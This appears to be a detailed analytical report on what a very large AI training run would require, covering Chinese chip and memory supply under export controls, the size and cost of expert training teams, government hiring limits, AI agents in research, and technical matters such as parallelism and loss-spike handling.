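The main Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, which ASML makes and TSMC uses to print its finest circuits. SMIC has to print each fine layer in several exposures with older machines. Every extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors that lower the yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work.

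Low yield is expensive, but SMIC could probably still make enough chips. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If a wafer holds 80 Ascend dies, 40% of them work, and each 910C needs two, the 800,000 910Cs for a 100-day run would take 50,000 wafers, less than a month of SMIC's advanced capacity. Even at a 20% yield, they would take less than two months.

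Memory is much scarcer. Wing Venture Capital's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* estimates that Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 910C-class chips in 2026. At that rate, making enough memory for 800,000 chips would take about three years. Huawei probably built many of its existing chips with foreign memory bought before the controls.

Estimates of Huawei's total output are similarly low. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's range equals 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. A single cluster containing the whole year's output would take five to thirteen months to complete the hundredfold run.

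A wider disruption to chip supply would probably hurt China more than the United States. Daniel Carey of Epoch AI calculates that chipmakers receive $15.20 of every $1,000 of final demand in China, compared with $5.70 in America, so China is about 2.7 times as exposed (summarised by Stewart). His measure includes the chips in cars, phones and washing machines, so it doesn't show who could train a large model. But in a crisis, Beijing would have to divide its factories' chips between AI and many other industries.

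### Why training on Huawei chips is hard

In a large training run, a slow connection or a single fault can hold up every chip. At the per-chip rate of interruptions that Meta recorded on its H100s, a cluster of 800,000 Ascends would be interrupted every three and a half minutes. Running a finished model is easier because a company can do it on a few chips, and if a server fails, users lose only the answers it was generating.

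Software is another difficulty. Training requires reliable code both for producing the model's answers and for calculating how each parameter should change, and small numerical errors can build up over weeks. Nvidia's customers have been finding and fixing such problems for many years.

DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, ran into these problems. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that it had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower connections between chips and worse software.

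Another handicap is that the 910C doesn't support FP8, the 8-bit number format DeepSeek trains in. DeepSeek has run its models on 910Cs by converting them to a different 8-bit format, INT8, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If a developer has to train in 16-bit arithmetic on the 910C, it can't halve the number of chips by switching to 8-bit, as it could with H100s. Huawei's newer 950 series supports FP8, and Tech Buzz China estimates that 4.5 to 5.1 of these chips equal one Blackwell. If that ratio holds for 8-bit training, the run would need about 550,000 to 620,000 of them.

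Epoch AI studied 1,604 Chinese job advertisements and guessed that the country's labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. The exceptions it lists include GLM-Image, an image generator with only 16 billion parameters.

The best evidence against this is LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. According to Machine Heart's *Beyond DeepSeek V4*, Meituan trained and runs this trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. The account relies partly on unnamed insiders, but if it is accurate, a Chinese company can now pretrain a large model without Nvidia chips. That wouldn't show that anyone could keep a cluster many times larger running for months.

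### The largest Chinese runs

The largest Chinese model of 2026 with published parameters is Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot AI announced in July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, while LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro each have 1.6 trillion (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*; Prothom Alo, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*).

Parameter counts only roughly indicate training compute. If K3 uses one parameter in thirty for each token, as Kimi K2 does, it has about 93 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens, which is a guess, C = 6ND gives 2.2e25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 took. On the same assumptions, LongCat-2.0 took about 1.3e25 FLOP. The true figures could easily be several times higher, especially with reinforcement learning, but the hundredfold run would still be far larger than either.

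K3 is nevertheless a strong model. In Moonshot's own tests it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, as scaling01 reports. (What such results show about the spread of know-how is a matter for a later section.)

Some of K3's strength may come from American hardware and models. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and using more of them in Thailand. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable (training on a stronger model's answers). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees, according to Stan (2026).

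Moonshot evidently depends on chips abroad. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's rival Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. American labs' defences against distillation have helped delay it, and the remote-access rule could push it into 2027.

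The new rule therefore affects runs far smaller than 2.1e27 FLOP. On 760 H100s, even a run the size of the K3 estimate would take well over two years.

### Could the state pool the chips?

Zakaria counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. If the state split the training run between eight sites, it would lose the equivalent of about a third of its training compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate for training over slow connections. It would then need about 920,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, which is about half of those in the country.

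Finding eight large sites would be difficult. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes a government-led programme that has spread computing centres across China's regions. The chips also differ in speed, memory and software, so fast ones would often wait for slow ones unless the team used a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo. Published tests of that method cover only far smaller models.

The state could simplify the run by using only 910Cs. At 40% utilisation, all 650,000 chips would finish in 123 days at one site or about 185 days across eight. At 20%, about what the Apertus team got on Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, the eight-site run would take a year, which exceeds the nine-month limit on useful training time. A Chinese government that cared more about having the model than about beating the Americans might accept the delay.

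China could afford the lost sales. Its six leading AI companies earn about $11 billion a year from AI, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. If the Chinese companies lost half their computing power for 100 days and their revenue fell in proportion, they would lose about $1.5 billion. The state could reduce the loss by letting them keep their H20s, which are better for serving users.

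The companies' research would suffer more. Moonshot expects to lose at least six months per release without its overseas chips, and a national run would take domestic chips from its competitors as well. Beijing would give up several good models made with little computation for one very large model whose quality nobody can guarantee. That seems unwise unless the state has a particular use for the larger model.

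### Do the controls work?

The Hudson Institute argues that export controls hold China back, because frontier AI rewards scale and China can't make enough good chips. It estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and expects the gap to reach perhaps 17 times by 2027. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

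Critics reply that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient and gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the lack of compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", as Fortune (2026) reports. Huawei has sold over a million Ascends, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 suggests that some buyers can train on Chinese chips. Beijing's decision to restrict the H20 also suggests that it will accept a shortage now to build up its own industry.

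Export controls clearly constrain a Chinese run of 2.1e27 FLOP in 2026. They have kept the best chips scarce in China, and the remote-access rule now covers the easiest way around the controls. The critics are probably right about efficiency, but it helps more with runs of 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP than with one of 2.1e27, which needs the chips however skilled the developer is.

How long this lasts depends mostly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Chinese factories made enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026 and doubled that in 2027, Huawei could build 750,000 to 900,000 chips of the 910C class in two years. The hundredfold run needs about that many, so a Chinese developer could do the run in 2028 on new domestic chips alone if it got nearly all of them and could keep them running.

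## How many people does it take, and can a newcomer hire them?

A team of 100 to 200 people could probably train a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4 if about 20 of them had worked on a large pretraining run before. A rich company could hire such a team for several hundred million dollars a year. A government paying civil service salaries almost certainly couldn't, but it could pay a company that already employs one.

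### The jobs

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier lab into six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and then into more than 60 tasks. A single large training run involves roughly seven jobs. Nobody has counted the people who can do each one, so the ratings in the last column are rough judgements.

| Job | What the person does | How rare the skill is |
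|---|---|---|
| Cluster operations | Keeps chips, network and cooling working, and replaces faulty machines | Common at cloud companies, rare at this scale |
| Distributed-training software | Writes the code that divides one model and its text among thousands of chips | Very rare |
| Low-level chip code | Writes kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on each chip | Rare, though many good kernels are public |
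| Data | Collects, filters and mixes the training text | Common, except for whoever chooses the mix |
| Architecture and scaling experiments | Trains small models to decide how to build the large one | Very rare |
| Reinforcement learning | Builds practice tasks and scoring procedures, and keeps the training stable | Rare but spreading |
| Evaluation | Tests the model during and after training | Fairly common |

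Running a cluster takes fewer people than one might expect from the number of faults. At the rate Meta recorded when it trained Llama 3.1-405B, faults would interrupt a run on 614,000 H100s about 310 times a day. But Meta's software handled nearly all of its interruptions, and its engineers had to do substantial manual work only three times in 54 days. At the same rate per GPU, the H100 run would need such work about twice a day. A run on 35,000 Rubins would need it about a dozen times in 100 days, if Rubins fail as often as H100s. Keeping three engineers on duty round the clock takes about 13 people on 40-hour weeks.

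Good chip code raises utilisation, which can cut the rent for the H100 run by more than a billion dollars, so a few engineers who can write it are worth very high salaries. A newcomer can also get some of the benefit for free. In 2022 Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues published FlashAttention, a kernel that speeds up a central step in language models by moving less data in and out of memory. Many developers now use it or its successors.

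The people who decide the design are harder to replace. Nathan Lambert, who worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that a lab can easily add people to gather data or create tests. He thinks it can't enlarge the group that makes final decisions about architecture and data, because every improvement has to fit into the same model. A lab also does only a few large pretraining runs a year, so few people have ever made those decisions.

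### Counting the people

Developers often publish a list of everyone who worked on a model, but these lists vary so much that the number of names is a poor guide to the size of the team.

| Model | People named | Narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 280 | 18 core contributors to pretraining |
| Llama 3 (2024) | over 500 | just over 200 who worked on it for at least two thirds of the project |
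| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 200 | roughly 150 in research and engineering |
| Tülu 3 (2024), no pretraining | over 20 | none |

OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 includes people who worked on policy, law and the product launch. Meta named everyone who had worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project's duration. DeepSeek included its data annotators, business staff and people who had since left. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors.

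The lists also leave people out. Microsoft built the supercomputer for GPT-4, but OpenAI's list of contributors omits the engineers who kept its data centres running. It also omits most of the contractors who rated answers and the outside programmers whose free software the labs use. A newcomer that rents a working cluster gets some of this help with it, so it has to hire fewer people than one that builds its own site.

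The most useful figure is probably 18, the number of core contributors to GPT-4's pretraining. Each led some part of the work, such as networking, optimisation or finding faulty hardware. Several also appear in other parts of the contributor list, including one headed "training run babysitting". The project evidently depended on a small group of people who understood several jobs.

Training a model for the first time takes far more people than retraining it. According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, work on GPT-4.5 began about two years before its launch. Alex Paino, who led the project's machine-learning side, said such a model takes "a lot of people, and a lot of time, and a lot of compute." When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked how many of its staff it would take to retrain GPT-4 from scratch with what they now knew, Paino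 guessed five to ten.

Lambert gives a similar ratio for the later stages of training, where he thinks advancing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Ai2's team of more than 20 people spent about four months on Tülu 3, using 100 to 600 GPUs at a time, and evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models. Lambert estimates that two to four good engineers could apply the same methods afterwards.

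The hundredfold run is somewhere between a first attempt and a repeat, since OpenAI has already come fairly close to it. A newcomer couldn't do it with ten people, because Paino's ten would start with OpenAI's software, data and earlier results. DeepSeek's 150 or so researchers and engineers are a better guide, since they built a competitive model with their own training system. But that model took only about 3e24 FLOP to train, so the newcomer would need more people with experience of very large clusters.

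### What the best people cost

In June 2025 Meta began probably the most expensive recruitment campaign in the industry's history. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few people in senior positions had received offers that large.

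The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted a package of about $250 million over four years. According to the Wall Street Journal, Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta that October.

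These sums are small next to Meta's spending on machines. Deitke's package averages $62.5 million a year, or about 0.04% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. If one researcher can make a cluster even 1% more productive, a company of Meta's size recovers that pay many times over.

Meta has had trouble keeping its recruits. Shengjia Zhao, who worked on reinforcement learning for GPT-4, became the new lab's chief scientist. But Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, who had also come from OpenAI, returned within about a month. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch is leaving too, after delaying his departure until Meta launched its Muse models. He stayed for about 11 months.

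Luke Metz has changed employers even more often. He led the infrastructure for GPT-4's reinforcement learning, left OpenAI to help found Thinking Machines, and returned to OpenAI in January 2026. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that he had joined Meta by August. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion, yet within a year of its public launch it lost Tulloch to Meta, and Metz and its technology chief, Barret Zoph, to OpenAI. A well-funded newcomer can evidently hire such people, but it may then lose them to rivals.

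Ordinary staff at the leading labs are expensive as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A newcomer that paid 20 experienced leaders $20 million a year each and another 130 people $1.5 million each would spend about $600 million a year on pay. That is a fifth of the rent in the H100 example and nearly half the rent for the 8-bit Rubin run. A large technology company could easily afford it. A start-up or a government would find it harder, though the chips would still cost more.

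Money alone may not be enough to hire researchers, since many could already afford to retire. They also care about their colleagues and about having enough chips to test their own ideas. A newcomer with a large cluster can offer the chips, which is a good reason to sign the contract for computing power before recruiting.

### Civil service pay and security checks

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. More than half of the top figure was a special allowance for technical staff, added to an ordinary civil service salary. Even with the allowance, the top figure was about $190,000, roughly an eighth of OpenAI's average stock-based pay.

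Some jobs at the institute don't require British citizenship. The institute requires a basic background check and prefers candidates who can pass a counter-terrorism check, which normally requires three years' residence in Britain. Higher clearances usually require five or ten years. A researcher who has just arrived from California could start some work at the institute but would struggle to join a secret project.

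American rules are stricter. The main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and most federal civil service jobs are open only to American citizens and nationals. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a post, and in 2025 a Top Secret clearance took around eight months more. An agency that began recruiting in January would not have a cleared engineer until about the end of the year. New staff could do unclassified work while they wait, but a classified cluster would have few people to run it in the first year.

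Governments have nevertheless hired some very good people. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In 2024 the equivalent American institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

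These institutes can offer early access to unreleased models and some influence over policy, and many of their staff took a pay cut because they wanted to work on safety. But most of these staff test models, so their experience is of limited use for running a cluster or writing distributed-training software. A national project would need engineers from the labs' training teams, who may not be as drawn to public service. It could offer them work on one of the world's largest training runs, but their current employers can offer that too.

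### Ways around the rules

Several governments already use employers outside the civil service. Argonne, the planned home of Solstice, is a federal laboratory, but a company set up by the University of Chicago runs it and employs its scientists, so they are outside the federal pay scale. Foreign staff still need extra approval. Japan has gone further with Noetra, a private company that can set its own salaries even though the state pays for nearly everything.

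A government can also borrow people for a short time. In December 2025 the American government announced the US Tech Force, which was to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years on salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The Army had already made four technology executives part-time reserve officers, including Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. Advisers like him can help a government choose a sensible plan and a competent contractor, but they can't run a cluster part-time.

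Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute built its Falcon models with researchers from LightOn, a small French company. The 2023 paper on Falcon's web data has only nine authors. Three of them, Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, left that year to found their own company. The institute got a strong team quickly by working with LightOn, but it lost much of that team after the first models.

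A government can avoid most of the hiring problem by contracting a frontier lab. The lab keeps paying its staff at market rates, and the government doesn't have to persuade anyone to move. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but these were for using AI in defence, not for a huge training run.

The employees may object. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Today a researcher who dislikes a government project can get a job at another lab within days. A secret training run would also need staff with security clearances. When the contract ended, the team would stay with the company, leaving the government with only the model.

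### Where the researchers come from

A project open only to citizens would lose a large part of America's AI research workforce. MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, traced the careers of authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 38% of those working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from abroad have since become citizens, so these figures only roughly indicate how many could get a security clearance.

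Meta's campaign relied even more heavily on immigrants. According to the New York Times, all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its new lab came from other countries, seven of them from China. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen who has no green card counts as exporting it to China, even if it happens in California. If the government applied those rules to the methods used in a frontier run, a lab would have to reorganise its teams.

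Governments can relax such restrictions when they want to. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in December 1942, while the United States and Italy were at war.

Immigration rules affect public employers more than rich companies. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa applications for skilled workers living abroad. The fee is 0.5% of the annual pay of a researcher earning $20 million a year, but more than half the top federal salary.

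China depends less on people trained abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. Of the 201 whose careers they could trace, more than half had never studied or worked outside China. A Chinese national project could therefore find most of its staff at home, although it would have to take the best of them from DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies that also need them.

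### Can AI agents do the work instead?

AI agents already do part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimated that agents in its research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work, measured by running time, for every workday by a person. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main success rates from a second report in November, all for work finished without human help.

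| Work given to agents | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs | not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | not given | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not reflect ability alone. The researchers also knew how to describe the tasks and could recognise a bad result. A newcomer without experienced staff might get less from the same agents.

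A 46% success rate on single tasks is far too low for an unattended project. If a project has ten such tasks and the agent's chances on each are independent, it will finish all ten without help about once in 2,400 attempts. Somebody has to notice which step went wrong and correct it. In the six months to August, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI.

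Monitoring is the most promising use, because agents can watch a run all night and call an engineer when something looks wrong. But agents fail at about one monitoring task in five, and mistakes are expensive when the H100 cluster rents for about $29 million a day, so a developer would be foolish to dismiss its human watchers yet. The low rate for serving code also matters, even to a developer with no users, because reinforcement learning uses much the same software to generate the model's attempts.

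OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If they are right, 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, and a newcomer could cut a team of 150 to about 90. The question was hypothetical and the respondents were enthusiastic users, so the true saving may well be smaller. A team could also probably spare 40% of its data engineers more easily than 40% of the people who choose the architecture.

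Agents are cheap compared with star researchers. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices outsiders pay. At that rate, agents for 100 people would cost about $60 million a year, slightly less than one year of Deitke's package. The bill could grow fast, because agent use at OpenAI has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

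An outsider who can rent these agents gets much of the benefit, but usually later than the labs. Mink, who writes for the newsletter The Rundown AI, points out that early access gives frontier labs time to work out how best to use a new model, and that their budgets let them use it heavily. OpenAI's agents can also search its internal code and past experimental results, which customers can't access. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models to develop competing ones, so a newcomer planning a frontier model would probably need special permission, which the supplier could withdraw in the middle of a training run.

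An outsider that can't rent the leading closed models, such as a Chinese company or a government that won't send secret code to a supplier, can download an open one. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter and fit on one server with eight of the newest Blackwell GPUs. The best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones. If an open model were seven months behind, its success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks might be closer to OpenAI's 23% in March than to its 46% in October. The outsider would then need more engineers, but it would still have far more help from AI than any lab had when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

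Agents may matter much more to a project that is just starting to build. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, several months before a site started today would be ready. If it succeeds and sells access, a government could open its cluster with a much smaller team than it would need in 2026. A government that can't buy access would still have to compete for the same few engineers or wait for open models to catch up.

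## What must a team know that is not written down?

Published papers and free software cover most of the methods for a training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's. Most of what they leave out is judgement, such as knowing which small-scale results to trust and which odd readings during a run to worry about.

Developers learned some of this in public. In 2022 Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Meta announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it would release the team's full daily logbook. *OPT*, a summary of the team's paper, reports at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months. Glenn Lockwood calculates from the logbook in *OPT-175B* that the job was running only 52 to 59% of the time. Two years later Meta used more than 16 times as many chips for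 Llama 3.1-405B and spent over 90% of the time on useful training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Between the two runs, engineers had turned much of their experience into software.

### Choosing the design from small experiments

A developer can usually afford to train the full-size model only once, so it settles the design on small ones. For Llama 3, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6e18 and 1e22 FLOP. At each budget it tried several sizes and found the one with the lowest loss. It then fitted a power law for the best number of training tokens, D, at a given amount of compute, C:

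D = A × C^α

Meta reports α = 0.53 and A = 0.29. Extending the line to 3.8e25 FLOP gave a recommendation of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters.

The published constants give about 10.5 trillion tokens, not the recommended 16.55 trillion. Reaching the recommended figure takes an exponent of about 0.538, so a difference of 0.008 in the exponent changes the answer by more than half. Meta also found that the loss depends less on the exact model size as compute budgets grow, so a moderate error does little harm.

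Meta's largest experiment in this series used about 1/3,800 of the compute of the final run. At the same ratio, the largest experiment for the hundredfold run would use 5.5e23 FLOP and cost less than $800,000 at $2 per H100-hour. A well-funded newcomer could afford many of that size.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, is harder to carry over. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the run wastes computation. The best value falls as models grow. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, gives it as proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of active parameters. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, the team's own settings imply a peak of roughly 0.00004. Meta used 0.00008, and its run was very stable. For a model with 3 trillion active parameters, the Abu Dhabi team's settings imply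 about 0.000014 and Meta's imply about 0.000029.

*How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model* describes a systematic method called μP, which scales a model's settings so that the best learning rate for a small version also works for a large one. Researchers have published the method but don't yet fully understand how it interacts with other settings.

Even good experiments can leave a team unsure what to do. The K2-Horizon team used three small models to test whether to halve its batch size. The smaller batch cut the training loss by 3 to 5%. On held-out text, the gain was about 1% for one model and 0.4% for another, and the third did slightly worse. The team halved the batch for its 375-billion-parameter model anyway.

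Improvements that depend on scale are the hardest results to interpret. Meta found that training its 8-billion-parameter model on a little high-quality mathematics at the end of its run raised its score on a school mathematics test by 24%. The same step made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, which probably already had the skill. Mixture of experts, by contrast, can save more compute in larger runs than in smaller ones, as in Davidson's example.

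Other ideas work in a small model but fail in a deep one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information from layer to layer. They looked promising, but training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, because amplification compounds. If each layer amplified a signal by a hypothetical 5%, the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would amplify it almost twentyfold. DeepSeek solved this by restricting the connections so that they can't amplify the signal.

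To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale, Davidson suggests training a model with this year's methods and last year's compute, then comparing the result with last year's scaling curve. He wants AI companies to publish such measurements. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes by Lockwood, quotes OpenAI engineers as saying that the company did "a number of very large de-risking runs" for that model. The procedure for fitting scaling curves is public, but companies have not published the list of improvements that still help at 1e26 FLOP. That list may well be the most valuable thing a newcomer lacks.

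### Splitting the model over many chips

Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores gradients and running averages as well as the parameters themselves. A model with 3 trillion parameters would need about 48 terabytes, or all the memory of 600 H100s, so plain data parallelism, in which every chip holds a full copy of the model, is impossible.

The usual alternative is fully sharded data parallelism. Each chip permanently stores only a small piece of every layer. Just before computing a layer, the chips collect its pieces from each other, and they discard them afterwards. They also split the batch of text between them, as in plain data parallelism. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, puts the extra communication at 50% and explains why the method eventually fails:

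- computing time = 6 × tokens in the batch × active parameters ÷ (speed of one chip × number of chips)
- sending time = 3 × size of all parameters ÷ (chips in a fast-linked group × network speed per chip)

Adding chips shortens the computing time but not the time spent sending data between them. In the hundredfold run with 4.2 trillion parameters, all active, 614,000 H100s would compute each update in about 23 seconds. With eight chips to a server and 400 gigabits a second per chip, sending the data would take about 63 seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time. With racks of 72 linked GPUs and the same network speed, sending would take 7 seconds.

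A second limit is that each chip needs at least one sequence of text to work on, or it must share one with other chips. A batch of 225 million tokens contains about 27,500 sequences of 8,192 tokens. On the H100 cluster, 22 chips would have to share each sequence. On 35,000 Rubins, most chips could have their own.

Developers get past these limits by also splitting the model in other ways.

| Method | What each chip gets | What limits it |
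|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | a slice of every layer | chips exchange data within every layer, so they need very fast links |
| Pipeline parallelism | a block of whole layers | chips wait for work at the start and end of each batch |
| Expert parallelism | some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | chips send every token to its experts and back |

Meta split each copy of Llama 3.1-405B into 8 tensor slices and 16 pipeline stages, and trained 128 copies in parallel on 16,384 chips. Chips in a pipeline idle for (P − 1) ÷ (V × M) times as long as they work, where P is the number of stages, V is the number of separate blocks of layers on each chip, and M is the number of pieces in the batch. With 16 stages, 16 pieces and one block per chip, the chips would idle almost as long as they worked. Using four smaller blocks per chip would cut the idle time to 23% of the working time.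 Meta also removed one layer from the first stage and one from the last because those stages have extra work to do.

The K2-Horizon team did not use pipeline parallelism because it judged that the time GPUs spent waiting would outweigh the memory saved. It kept tensor and expert parallelism inside servers of eight GPUs. The tradeoffs would have been different for either team with a different machine or model.

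Poor technical choices are expensive because they lower utilisation, so the team has to rent more chips. *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model* puts DeepSeek-V3's utilisation at about 21%, roughly half of Llama 3.1-405B's, largely because mixture-of-experts models send so much data between chips.

Free software such as PyTorch, and the K2-Horizon team's own xLLM, can split a model in most of these ways. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches the subject to supercomputer users with lessons from real runs. Finding the right combination of methods for a new cluster still takes experiments and people who understand both the model and the network. Meta wrote its own programs to predict the memory use and speed of each configuration.

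### Keeping the training stable

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss. The model may recover within a few steps or not at all. If it doesn't recover, engineers go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and resume training from there.

Deciding how far to roll back after a loss spike takes a lot of judgement, as the training logs of the largest K2-Horizon model show. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked there. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but then it hit more spikes. It resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 let it continue.

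The team deliberately lets its monitoring program keep retrying so that an engineer can tell from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint is suspect. The engineer then decides how far to go back, which must be far enough to keep the spike from returning without throwing away more good work than necessary. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, a little under 1% of the pretraining run. The same share of the hundredfold run on H100s would cost about $27 million in rent.

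DeepSeek found that rollbacks alone didn't stop the spikes from coming back in V4. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing of tokens to experts seemed to make worse. DeepSeek capped those values at 10 and chose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. The second remedy takes about 20% more time, so DeepSeek's software switches it on only for a while after a spike. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

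An engineer who sees a spike during training has to work out whether the model, the arithmetic or the data caused it. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a cap of 16 that the developers added after spikes appeared, and only to certain experts in the last layers. They traced other spikes to calculating token positions with too little precision. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two early spikes that came from faulty text, such as a single token repeated through a whole sequence.

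Rounding errors are harder to notice because they may not cause a spike. The 16-bit format FP16 has only about three significant digits. If a program adds 1 to a running total 10,000 times in this format, the total sticks at 2,048 because the next number the format can hold is 2,050. According to a second-hand account in the notes on Patel's site, an error of this kind in sums of gradients damaged GPT-4's training early on.

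Meta looked for such errors in Llama 3 by splitting the model over chips in different ways and comparing the losses. It fixed several, partly by summing gradients in 32-bit numbers. The K2-Horizon team's public code also sums gradients this way. A new team can copy this fix, but it also needs to make a habit of running the comparison.

Expert routing can fail when the router sends too few tokens to some experts, which then stop learning and waste part of the model's capacity. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes runs that looked balanced at first, until some experts collapsed and the loss stopped falling. Arcee tried several changes, but each helped only for a while. Short of time, it then made six changes at once. A bug had also switched off one of its stabilising measures. In *Frontier Model Training Methodologies*, Wa advises teams to change one variable at a time, which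 is sensible if the schedule allows it. Arcee's didn't, so its report gives little evidence of which of the six changes mattered.

Counting the tokens that reach each expert isn't a sufficient check either. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) found that experts can die while the router's statistics still look normal. With better measurements, the training run had only one loss spike.

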